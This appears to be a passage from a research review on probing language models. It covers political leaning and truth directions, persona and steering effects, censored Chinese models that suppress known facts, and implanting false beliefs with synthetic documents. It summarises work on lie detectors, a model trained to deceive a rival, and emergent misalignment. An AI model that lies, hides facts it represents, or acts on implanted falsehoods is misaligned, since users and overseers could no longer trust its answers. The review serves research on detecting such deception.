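GPT-4o wrote left-leaning and right-leaning statements about events in 970 news headlines. The researchers trained separate probes for each dimension in eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Average accuracy ranged from 92 to 96 percent across the models. These probes lost less accuracy on statements from other sources than a single left–right probe did.

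Hu and colleagues also measured the correlation between the directions for different concepts. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality, a left-wing concept, and civil authority, a right-wing one, had a correlation of 0.85. By layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. A probe at an early layer could therefore confuse two positions that most people would put on opposite sides. As in Tam's study, high accuracy shows that a model represents the leaning of a statement, but does not show that the model has the same leaning.

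### Steering a model's political output

Researchers test whether a direction affects what a model writes by changing the activations along it during text generation, a method called steering. Tam used 150 unfinished sentences on contested subjects as prompts, and either removed the partisan component at layer 18 or pushed it toward one party by 15 to 30 percent of the activations' overall size. The table summarizes three of the published examples.

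| Prompt | Partisan component removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Medicare for All would" | Worse patient care and less freedom for doctors | Fairer health coverage for every American | A "nightmare for taxpayers" |
| "Repealing Obamacare would" | A public health crisis | A "reckless" move | Higher costs for people with existing illnesses |
| "Packing the Supreme Court would be" | A disaster for democracy | A "grave threat" to democracy | "A power grab by Trump", followed by an argument that adding justices is constitutional |

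The Medicare example is a clear reversal. Tam describes the effects across all 150 prompts as systematic and predictable, but the other two examples in the table are less clear. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whether it was pushed left or right. On the Supreme Court, pushing the model left made it criticize expansion and pushing it right made it defend expansion as legal, although expansion is mainly a Democratic proposal. Removing the component did not make the model neutral either, since its completion about Medicare for All was recognizably conservative. Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along more than one direction, or that later layers may restore the removed component.

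Steering also led the model to invent sources. It attributed the "nightmare for taxpayers" line to a real Republican congressman and the "grave threat" line to Barack Obama. Tam could not trace either quotation. The direction seems to encode who belongs to each side as well as what each side thinks.

Tam argues that a model infers a user's politics and adjusts its answer along this direction. The steering results show that this is possible but not that it happens in ordinary use, because the researcher changed the activations manually and the prompts contained no information about the user. A direct test would give the model prompts from liberal and conservative users, check whether its activations shifted along the direction, and then remove that shift to see whether the answers still differed.

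In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), changing 256 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B shifted its average position on a political questionnaire in the intended direction across 11 paraphrased prompts. Hu and colleagues steered Mistral 7B on the question of whether to tax the rich to provide for the poor. Steering it to the right changed the most likely next word in the intermediate layers from "positive" to "negative", but the last two layers replaced it with the beginning of "subjective".

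Hu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that a model's output can conceal its internal intention. The example is some evidence for a late step that favors neutral language. It is weaker evidence about the model's own opinion, because the steering created the "negative" response. Hu and colleagues also found that stronger steering made longer answers less coherent, so a large shift in stance may partly reflect damage to the model's ability to write.

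### Whether truth and viewpoint can be measured separately

Truth probes are usually trained on uncontroversial statements, such as "Paris is in France", that Democrats and Republicans both judge correctly. The labels would be the same whether they marked what is true, what a Democrat would agree with, or what a Republican would agree with, so a perfect score on these statements can't show which of the three a probe has learned.

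Kozlowski and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained truth probes on their pairs of Wikipedia statements and applied them to 360 claims about subjects such as climate change and election fraud. With no system prompt, their standard linear probe assigned a median 86 percent probability of being true to the claims that liberals were expected to endorse. The same probes gave different readings when the model had a partisan persona.

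That 86 percent could mean that many of the claims are true, that the model holds liberal beliefs about disputed claims, or that the probe partly detects political viewpoint. The study doesn't show which of these explanations apply because the claims have no truth labels. Their party labels come from another language model, GPT-5-mini, which predicted which side would endorse each claim.

A better control would vary truth and party independently. It would need both true and false statements that appeal to each side, ideally all on one topic. The example below uses statements about the climate, with invented probe scores, w · (h − μ).

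| | Favors the left | Favors the right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Human activity is the main cause of recent warming (2) | Warming will have some positive effects (−1) |
| False | Nuclear power is a major cause of warming (1) | The sun is the main cause of recent warming (−2) |

The effect of truth, T, is the average difference between true and false statements within each column. The effect of party, P, is the average difference between left-favoring and right-favoring statements within each row:

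T = ((2 − 1) + (−1 − (−2))) / 2 = 1

P = ((2 − (−1)) + (1 − (−2))) / 2 = 3

This probe responds three times as strongly to party as to truth. The gap between the human-activity and sun statements always equals T + P, which is 4 points here. A researcher who tested only those statements couldn't tell how much of the gap came from truth and how much from party, and might conclude that the probe reads truth very well. A probe that reads truth and not partisanship should have a large T and a P close to zero.

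A real test would need many statements in each cell, matched for length, negation and familiarity, and surveys to establish which side favors them. Even then, a large P could come from a model with biased beliefs that the probe read perfectly. The researcher could check by asking the model about each statement directly. If the model correctly rejected the claim about nuclear power and used that fact in later reasoning, a high truth reading for the claim would count against the probe.

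Measuring the angle between the truth direction and the partisan direction is a useful second check. If they are at right angles, pushing the activations along one doesn't change the other probe's score at that layer. But the two scores could still be correlated across a set of statements in which most of the true ones favor the left, so the balanced set of statements remains necessary.

A researcher could also shift the model's activations along the partisan direction and apply the truth probe at a later layer. If the probe's readings changed for climate claims but not for claims about cities, partisanship would be affecting how the model represents the truth of political claims, or at least how the probe reads it. No change would be weaker evidence that the two are independent, since Tam's results suggest that one direction captures only part of the model's partisanship.

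There is also evidence that models store what is true and what someone believes in the same place. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, studied prompts in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. Capable models correctly answer blue when asked what Anna believes and red when asked about the actual cup. The researchers found a shared "slot" that holds the color and a separate mechanism that selects whose version of the facts to use. When they swapped the part of the activations that carried Anna's belief into the question about reality, the result moved 87 to 95 percent of the way to Anna's color in three models.

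The experiment used beliefs stated in the prompt, so its result may not apply to partisan beliefs that a model learned in training. If it does apply, a probe that reads only the slot would report whichever version of the facts the model had selected. The probe could then give a high reading for "the sun is the main cause of recent warming" just because the question was about what skeptics think. Researchers could test for this by putting the same claim after "In reality" and after "Climate skeptics believe that", and checking whether the reading matches the facts in both cases or changes to match the skeptics' view.

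## Whether internal truth readings change when a model takes on a persona

If a truth probe reads whichever version of the facts a model has selected, an instruction to play a skeptical radio host could change the probe's reading as well as the model's answer. Researchers tested for such changes in three 2026 studies, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow because it changes a model's statements but barely changes its truth readings. Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that a one-sentence political persona reorganizes a model's representations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues report in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) that readings can reverse within a few turns.

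### Historical characters and their mistakes

Sturgeon and colleagues chose characters from the past because historians know roughly what people of an era believed, and later science has settled many of the questions. They used ten real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 statements of each kind in the table. The examples in the table are for Darwin and come from their summary of the work.

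| | Darwin would have accepted | Darwin would have rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False today | An invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, transmits light | The sun orbits the earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between falsehoods the character accepts and falsehoods it rejects, matched by topic. If the persona raises truth readings more for the accepted falsehoods, the character's views are a more likely cause than a general tolerance for false statements.

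The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B each persona in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, placed in the prompt without the character's name
- persona fine-tuning, which is further training on 300 answers written in character
- character training, a longer procedure in which the model learns from a written account of the character's voice and worldview, then from its own descriptions of itself in that role

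The model mostly adopted the personas. When the researchers asked for its name, birthplace and occupation, a judge model rated all of its answers as in character when the persona came from the system prompt, 98 percent when it came from fine-tuning, and about half when it came from the biographical facts.

The truth probe was built from plain true and false statements with no persona. To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled its readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. On this scale, a claim that rises from 0.2 to 0.3 has moved by a tenth of the gap between the two averages.

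Persona fine-tuning shifted the probe's scores for false claims the character would accept by only 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B. On Llama, these claims ended at 0.43, compared with 0.86 for true claims the character would also accept. This implies that they started at about 0.38, so the probe already scored these old but plausible errors well above typical false statements before the training.

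### Challenging a claim and reasoning from it

A probe might miss a change that shows up in behavior, so the researchers added two tests adapted from work on implanted facts. In both, they wrote a false claim into the conversation as if the model had just asserted it. In the *challenge test*, they followed the claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model then classified the reply as defending the claim, retracting it or hedging. In the *downstream-reasoning test*, they followed the claim with a question whose answer depends on it. After a claim about the aether, for example, the question could be whether light would cross a space without aether.

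After persona fine-tuning, Llama defended 14 percent of the false claims its character would accept and reasoned consistently from 35 percent of them. It defended only 0.5 percent of the false claims the character would reject, and 65 percent of the true claims the character would accept. So the persona made the model somewhat more committed to the character's false beliefs, but still much less committed to them than to the character's true beliefs.

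The models sometimes retracted a claim while staying in character. When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin replied that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This makes the challenge test harder to interpret, because the prompt for Darwin describes a modest man who acknowledges uncertainty, and such a character might back down from a claim that the model represented as true. But modesty can't explain the whole result, since the same characters stood by most of their true claims.

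The model was more likely to defend claims with higher probe readings, but the correlation was weak (0.21). Among the fine-tuned personas, the model defended about 27 percent of claims whose probe reading was one standard deviation above average, and about 7 percent of those one standard deviation below. A relationship remained when the researchers used the change in each claim's reading instead of the reading itself. This suggests that the correlation isn't only due to some claims being more plausible than others, which could raise both the reading and the chance that the model defends the claim.

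### Character training and emergent misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehavior that appears after narrow training. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice may begin to praise dictators in conversations unrelated to medicine. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on such advice and tested it on 13 categories of statement, from denials of historical atrocities to ordinary facts. The table compares the three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B.

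| Training | Shift in truth reading | False claims defended | False claims used in later reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not fully comparable, because the 0.12 for character training is the difference between the shifts for accepted and rejected falsehoods, while the other two figures measure a simple rise. At a later layer, that difference was 0.20 for character training and about zero for persona fine-tuning, so the ordering holds.

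The figures in the emergent misalignment row cover different sets of claims. The 0.28 covers only denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the 56 and 82 percent cover all 13 categories, including ordinary facts such as which country Paris is the capital of. The model often defended false claims even in the ordinary categories, where truth readings had moved by only about 0.01, so some of the 56 percent reflects a general tendency to defend false claims. The model defended only 35 percent of the ordinary truths it had asserted, so this was not simply a tendency to defend whatever it had said.

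Many of the statements with the largest shifts are partly value judgments, such as one that calls Hitler a visionary leader. A higher truth reading for that statement could reflect a change in the model's values more than in its factual beliefs. The conspiracy theory category is closer to politicized facts and includes the claim that climate change is a hoax invented to control populations. Readings for false statements in that category rose by 0.16 on Llama and 0.02 on Qwen.

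The amount of training doesn't seem to explain why emergent misalignment had a larger effect than persona fine-tuning. The misaligned Llama was trained on 7,049 examples, so the researchers trained another copy of Llama, with the same settings, on the same number of examples in the character of Ada Lovelace. Truth readings rose by 0.17 for Lovelace's accepted falsehoods and by 0.44 for the misaligned model's claims about atrocities. The Lovelace model defended 3 percent of its false claims, and the misaligned model defended 46 percent. This check used only one character.

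Character training also lowered the readings for modern truths that the character's era rejected, and the model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama. Prompting and persona fine-tuning did not clearly lower these readings. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning selects a character the model can already play, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. The results fit that explanation, but the experiments did not test the mechanism.

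### A selective shift from the prompt alone

Role-play that moves readings only slightly along the false-to-true scale can still shift them consistently. With only a system prompt, Llama's readings for accepted falsehoods rose by 0.86 relative to those for rejected falsehoods, and the gap was positive for all 15 characters. The 0.86 is in units of the probe's raw score, w · (h − μ) in the earlier formula, and is not a fraction of the distance from false to true.

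At one layer, accepted falsehoods rose only relative to the other statements, because their raw readings fell least. The system prompt lowered the average raw reading by 0.91 for accepted falsehoods, 1.88 for rejected falsehoods and 1.61 for truths that the character would accept. Probes trained on plain text transferred poorly to chat prompts at that layer, so the order of the three numbers deserves more weight than their size.

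Some of the effect may come from added context of any kind. Thirty-two facts about a character's life produced a relative shift of 0.88 at the same layer, but the same number of facts about other historical people produced 0.67, and encyclopedia-style facts with no persona produced 0.33. On Qwen, the system prompt produced a relative shift of only 0.03 of the distance from false to true, and the shift appeared in nine of the 15 characters.

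The researchers also tested whether the truth probe was just detecting what Darwin would say. A separate probe was 95 percent accurate at telling falsehoods Darwin would accept from ones he would reject, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is evidence that the model represents a character's agreement separately from truth, although the two readings could still move together.

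### Partisan personas and an unchanged probe

Kozlowski and colleagues used much shorter prompts, such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican." They started with words rather than claims, measuring how far Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 9,493 common words leaned toward "liberal" or "conservative" and toward "good" or "bad".

With no persona, a word's political leaning was unrelated to how far it leaned toward good (a correlation of 0.02). With the liberal persona, words that leaned liberal also leaned toward good (0.75), and with the conservative persona, words that leaned conservative leaned toward good (0.79). The differences between the two personas resembled those between simpler word models that the researchers had trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The researchers call this reorganization because the persona changes how the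 model's concepts relate to one another, as well as adding a "conservative" signal.

They then trained three kinds of truth classifier on ordinary Wikipedia facts with no persona and applied them unchanged to the 360 partisan claims under each persona. All three used the internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model replied.

On ordinary facts, the three classifiers' accuracy started at 94 to 99 percent and stayed high, except that the one built on sparse-autoencoder features fell from 97 to 88 percent with the conservative persona. On claims that liberals were expected to endorse, the standard linear probe's median reading rose from 86 percent "true" with no persona to 98 percent with the liberal persona. With the conservative persona, all three classifiers' medians fell below 50 percent.

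For claims that conservatives were expected to endorse, readings were higher with the conservative persona than with the liberal one, but many remained on the untrue side. The model's answers showed a similar pattern. Even as a conservative Republican, Llama rarely denied that climate change is real, so giving a model a party label is quite a different test from explicitly telling it to doubt climate science.

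Since the classifiers stayed the same, the personas must have changed the activations, but it is less clear what the change means. The classifiers may be detecting what the current speaker would affirm. High accuracy on ordinary facts doesn't rule this out, because liberals and conservatives agree about those facts, and such a classifier would get them right under every persona. Its readings would also shift on the partisan claims much as these did.

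The partisan claims also have no truth labels, so a drop from 86 percent to below 50 could be a loss of accuracy on a well-supported claim or an improvement on an exaggerated one.

### Readings that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues worked with yes-or-no questions and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote both possible answers into the conversation as the model's reply, one at a time, and read the activations at the token "Yes" or "No". They could then compare the right answer with the wrong one, whichever the model would have chosen. Their summary is the *margin score*:

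margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score, q is a question, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the other answer. Σ adds up the difference between the two scores for every question. If the question is whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and "No" scores 3 while "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead. A negative total means that, overall, the probe scores the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

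The margin is the probe's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong one, so lowering both scores equally doesn't change it. The margin is also negative if the probe classes both answers as false but scores the wrong one slightly higher.

The researchers first trained a probe on questions with no earlier conversation. They then added a conversation in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model answered two example questions with the opposite of the right answer. After this, the probe's readings on new science questions reversed. The reversal on its own is weak evidence about what the model believes, because the probe may have learned to detect the expected answer rather than the true one. These are usually the same, since a model is normally rewarded for true answers, but on opposite day the expected answer is the false one.

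As a control, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts, labeled according to the facts, to the probe's training data. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would misclassify half its training examples. The researchers applied the improved probe to two scripted conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

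The probe still reversed on questions related to each conversation, while margins for general science questions stayed positive. Behavior followed the same pattern. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy fell from 78 percent to 0 on questions about chakras, but only from 99 to 95 percent on general facts. The chakra result is easier to interpret than the consciousness result, because the consciousness questions treat "no" as the factual answer to whether the model has subjective experience, and philosophers dispute that answer.

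Other experiments suggest that the role matters more than the subject. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories on similar subjects had much weaker effects. After the chakra conversation, the user asked the model to review its replies for problems, and the model criticized them. This single exchange partly restored the readings. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, not a lasting change in what the model knows. They tested only a few conversations, none about partisan politics.

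### Whether the fact is still there when a reading reverses

A reversed reading may reflect the probe's training data more than the model. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true value and the value the model should report are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish the two.

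After training to play the game, Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival every time. In those conversations, the ally-trained probe ranked the values almost perfectly backward, with an AUC of 0.006. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was available throughout. However, the prompt states the value, so the second probe may be reading a retained copy of it. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Still, the ally-trained probe's problem applies directly to Kozlowski and colleagues' probes, whose training data contained no case in which the speaker would deny a fact.

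von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a similar test with personas. Their 15 characters included a flat-earther, a conspiracy theorist and an astronomer who believes that the sun circles the earth. They kept 1,486 questions that each of three models had answered correctly as the default assistant and incorrectly in character. They then placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognizing the prompt.

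On Llama 3.3 70B, probes from earlier work had AUCs ranging from 0.33 to 0.90, while a new probe reached 0.976. The new probe's training data included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, such as "always answer with No" when the right answer was yes. Another test showed why such examples were needed. When the correct answer to a sum violated a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it, all but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, apparently because they had been detecting whether an answer followed instructions.

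So a model can play a flat-earther while its activations still distinguish the assistant's answer from the character's. This adds a different kind of evidence for Sturgeon and colleagues' view of role-play. It also shows how an ordinary probe's readings could change a lot even though that distinction remains. It doesn't show that the model uses the preserved fact while in character.

The result also raises a question about Sturgeon and colleagues' own probe. In von Klinski and colleagues' test, a probe trained on plain statements scored only 0.61, while one trained on the same facts in chat format scored 0.89. But von Klinski and colleagues read the plain-statement probe at layer 18. Sturgeon and colleagues used layer 56 for their main Llama results because their probe failed on chat prompts at some earlier layers. At layer 56, their probe ranked ordinary true statements above false ones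 with an AUC of 0.92, so it may not have the same weakness.

Retraining a probe for each condition can also change its readings. Jayabahu compared a probe retrained for one version of a prompt with a probe carried over unchanged from another version. Both were perfect on truthful conversations, but on the same deceptive ones their AUCs were 0.080 and 0.986. Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probe for each fine-tuned model but kept the original for prompts. Under emergent misalignment, readings for denials of atrocities rose by 0.48 with the original probe and 0.29 with the retrained one, so that finding doesn't depend on retraining. The relative shift from character training was 0.20 with the retrained probe but only 0.04 with the original. It was 0.39 when the researchers kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 of the scale for the new model. The lower readings for modern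 truths are less certain because they did not appear with the original probe.

### Why "shallow" and "reorganized" can both be right

The three main studies measured different things, as the table shows.

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Kozlowski and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Historical character | Liberal or conservative | Side taken in a conversation |
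| Claims that moved or might have moved | Settled falsehoods | Partisan claims without truth labels | Questions related to the conversation |
| Token read | End of a statement in the user's message | Last token before the model's reply | The model's "Yes" or "No" |
| Main score | Share of the distance from false to true | Probability of "true" | Right answer minus wrong answer |
| Largest model | 70 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |

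Model size can't explain the disagreement between the first two studies. Both tested Qwen 3 8B, and Kozlowski and colleagues found broadly similar effects in eight models, including a Llama with 70 billion parameters. Within the Gemma family, though, Lampinen and colleagues saw readings reverse in the models with 27 and 12 billion parameters but change little in the one with 4 billion. They could not tell whether size itself was the reason or the small model just followed long conversations poorly.

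The choice of score explains some of the contrast. A probability of 86 percent corresponds to a raw score of about 1.8, so lowering the score by 1.8 brings the probability down to 50 percent. Raising a clear falsehood's score by the same amount, from −6 to −4.2, moves its probability only from 0.2 to 1.5 percent. A persona could therefore shift every claim's raw score equally and still appear to affect the uncertain claims much more than the obvious falsehoods. The choice of summary also matters, since Sturgeon and colleagues' results for the same kind of persona can be described as both "barely moved toward true" and "consistently favored over matched falsehoods." Raw scores from different probes have no common unit, so we can't tell from the published numbers whether partisan prompts moved activations further than historical ones did.

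The token at which a reading is taken also matters. Kozlowski and colleagues found that differences between personas in how concepts related to each other were about twice as large at the last token as on average across the prompt. The model prepares its reply at the last token, so the persona's coming answer may have its strongest influence there. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they moved the statements from the user's message to the model's own turn. But von Klinski and colleagues point out that a statement supplied by the researcher isn't necessarily one the model would make itself. Nobody has yet taken readings for the partisan claims at the position Sturgeon and colleagues used, or for the historical claims just before a reply. Poulis and colleagues showed, without using personas, that the layer and the instruction can also change a truth direction.

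The topic of a claim has the most consistent effect on how readings change. In all three studies, readings for ordinary facts either held up better than readings for claims connected to the role or moved in ways that left true and false well separated. The reason partisan claims move more than historical errors is unknown. One possibility is that modern text almost never defends the aether but contains both sides of most partisan disputes, so the model has a weaker default position on those disputes for the persona to override. Another is that the partisan claims include more judgments and predictions, on which a model may have no fixed belief. Neither explanation can be tested because the truth labels are missing.

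These differences leave one conflict unexplained. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe on opposite-day prompts, and von Klinski and colleagues took a similar precaution by training theirs on instructions to answer wrongly, yet only the first probe's readings reversed. The most obvious difference is that von Klinski and colleagues asked a single question after a short description of a character, while Lampinen and colleagues tested their model after a whole conversation in which it appeared to commit to the claims. A long conversation may change representations in a way that a short prompt doesn't. But the two studies also used different models, questions and tokens, and nobody has varied the length of the conversation while keeping the rest the same.

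For politicized facts, the most useful next experiment would combine the strengths of these designs. It would test the model on the balanced set of true and false partisan statements as the default assistant, as a conservative Republican and as the skeptical radio host, both in single questions and in long conversations. The probe would be trained on data that includes cases where the true answer breaks an instruction. If the reading for human-caused warming stayed high while the radio host denied it, the denial would look like role-play. If the reading fell even with that probe, researchers would need the downstream-reasoning test to tell whether the model was also drawing conclusions from the host's version of the facts.

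## Training that changes the answer and training that changes the belief

A persona lasts only as long as the prompt or conversation that sets it up. Training changes a model's weights, so it can make the model give a false answer in every conversation, even when nothing in the prompt favors that answer.

Suppose a developer wants a model to deny that humans are causing global warming. Rewarding the model for denying the claim or changing the subject might *suppress* the fact, leaving it in the weights but keeping it out of the answers. Training the model on thousands of articles from an imaginary world in which the sun is responsible might instead *replace* the fact, so that the model also reasons as though the sun were the cause. Both models would give the same wrong answer to the direct question, but only the model with the suppressed fact would be contradicting something it knew.

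The best evidence about suppression comes from models that Chinese companies have trained to avoid or deny politically sensitive facts, while the best evidence about replacement comes from experiments in which researchers implant invented facts in models.

### Censored models that sometimes answer correctly

Since August 2023, Chinese regulations have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and restrict political content. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the time, while the other five refused at most 2.8 percent of the time. Some of the Chinese models' wrong answers disputed the question, some left out the key facts and some invented false ones. One model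 described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

That answer doesn't show whether the model knew who Liu was. Censorship also removes material from the Chinese internet, and Pan and Xu note that this leaves gaps in what a model can learn.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) looked for the missing knowledge in two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 32 and 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 censored topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, the Falun Gong movement and the treatment of Uyghurs. The larger Qwen model answered each question five times. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average accuracy and used 90 for the final test.

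To build an answer key, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, each question 20 times. They used other models to extract claims from the answers and check them, then kept the claims that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers. This produced more than 1,500 reference facts. For a question about why Liu was detained in late 2008, one fact is that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto calling for democratic freedoms.

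Each Qwen model then answered every question ten times, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. In the last three rows of the table, a fact counts as right if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it.

| | Qwen3, 32 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | GPT-4.1 mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts stated in a single answer | 44.9% | 14.1% | 82.0% |
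| Answers contradicting at least one fact | 36.6% | 45.4% | 3.9% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Facts right over ten answers | 68.8% | 26.5% | 97.8% |
| Facts contradicted over ten answers | 22.2% | 43.8% | 0.8% |
| Facts never mentioned in ten answers | 9.0% | 29.8% | 1.4% |

The correct answers are evidence of retained knowledge because most of these facts are hard to guess. Suppose a model knew nothing about Liu's detention and picked at random from 100 plausible reasons. Its chance of naming Charter 08 at least once in ten tries would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 percent. On a yes-or-no question, its chance of guessing correctly at least once would be 1 − 0.5^10, or about 99.9 percent, so an occasional correct answer would not be evidence that the model knew the fact.

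This reasoning applies to one fact at a time. The smaller model never mentioned 29.8 percent of the facts, and it may not have learned some of them. Casademunt and colleagues found that some methods recover more true answers, but none removes all the falsehoods.

A model can also answer a question accurately in one language and refuse it in another. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The model answered all 32 politically sensitive questions accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship.

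Frank's results also show why counting refusals isn't enough. Qwen3-8B refused a quarter of the sensitive Chinese prompts, while two newer Qwen3.5 models refused none. But the newer models' answers scored the maximum of 5 for how closely they followed the Chinese government's narrative. A single AI judge assigned those scores, so the exact values are uncertain.

### Whether the models can recognize their own falsehoods

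Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen model its own answers as though another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of false answers flagged and the share of truthful answers accepted. The larger model scored 86.3 percent and the smaller one 83.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8 and 96.3 percent on the same two sets of answers. The researchers left out answers whose truthfulness was mixed, which probably made the task easier for all the models.

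Scores fell when the researchers asked a model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate or biased, to 75.3 percent for the larger model and 34.4 percent for the smaller one. The smaller model reported a problem after 52 percent of its truthful answers but only 21 percent of its untruthful ones. A model's denial of an error is therefore weak evidence that it believes what it wrote.

The researchers also applied probes they had trained on unrelated data, which reached a balanced accuracy of 71.3 percent for the larger model and 82.7 percent for the smaller one. They interpret this as further evidence that the models represent the truth about censored topics.

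The probes' training data makes that interpretation doubtful. Each training pair contained the same true sentence twice, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The training data contained no false statements, so the probes may have learned to detect the instruction instead of the truth. On a standard set of true and false answers, their AUCs were only 0.61 and 0.53. They may have learned to detect a deceptive way of responding that censored questions also trigger. That would still be some evidence of suppression, since a model that had learned only the official version would have no other answer to suppress.

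### What the censored answers leave open

The researchers chose questions that tended to produce falsehoods, so the percentages don't measure how often Qwen models are wrong about China in general. They scored a refusal as 50 out of 100 when selecting, so questions the model answered with false claims were more likely to be included than questions it always refused.

The answer key also came from a model. Some of its entries are easy to check, such as the year the founder of Falun Gong left China. Others are interpretations, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after a 2019 incident in the Hong Kong metro. An answer that contradicts an interpretation isn't necessarily false. GPT-4.1 mini's score of 97.8 percent is also partly circular, because the facts came from its own earlier answers.

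A correct answer might also come from a character other than the Assistant. Casademunt and colleagues observed that a censored model can be much more truthful when it speaks as another character, and ordinary sampling could occasionally produce one. Such an answer would show that training had not erased the fact from the weights, but if beliefs belong to the Assistant character, as Marks and colleagues argue, it wouldn't show that the censored Assistant believes the fact.

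### Implanting a false fact

In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers try to change what a model believes by training it on invented documents. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this procedure:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, with supporting evidence and consequences.
2. Have a language model write thousands of documents from that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and revise them.
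3. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train an existing model to predict the text. The web pages make the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For comparison, they put each claim in a persuasive system prompt and tried editing the model's weights directly. The weight editing worked poorly.

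Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of a belief in three ways. *Generality* is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. After training a model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment budget. *Robustness* is whether the model keeps the claim after a warning that its training contained something false, while looking for errors in a text, or during a four-turn debate. The third measure is whether the model's *internal representations* of the claim resemble those of true statements.

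Prompting and document training both led models to use most of the claims in indirect tasks, but only claims from document training usually held up under scrutiny. The outcome depended on how plausible the claim was. The last column of the table describes a stricter probe, which the researchers trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements.

| Type of false claim | Example | Under scrutiny | Stricter probe |
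| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually kept | Detected none |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually kept | Missed three of five |
| Technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually kept | Detected most |
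| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected most |

Slocum and colleagues trained some models on varied documents and others on paraphrases of a single description. When asked directly, both groups repeated the claim about equally often, but the models trained on paraphrases used it much less in indirect reasoning. An evaluator who asks only direct questions could therefore mistake a memorized answer for a belief.

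Even successfully implanting a claim doesn't erase everything the model had learned. In one case, a model's reasoning about cakes included the common advice of 350°F but ended with 450°F. A model trained to attribute global warming to the sun might likewise report correctly that climate scientists attribute it to human activity.

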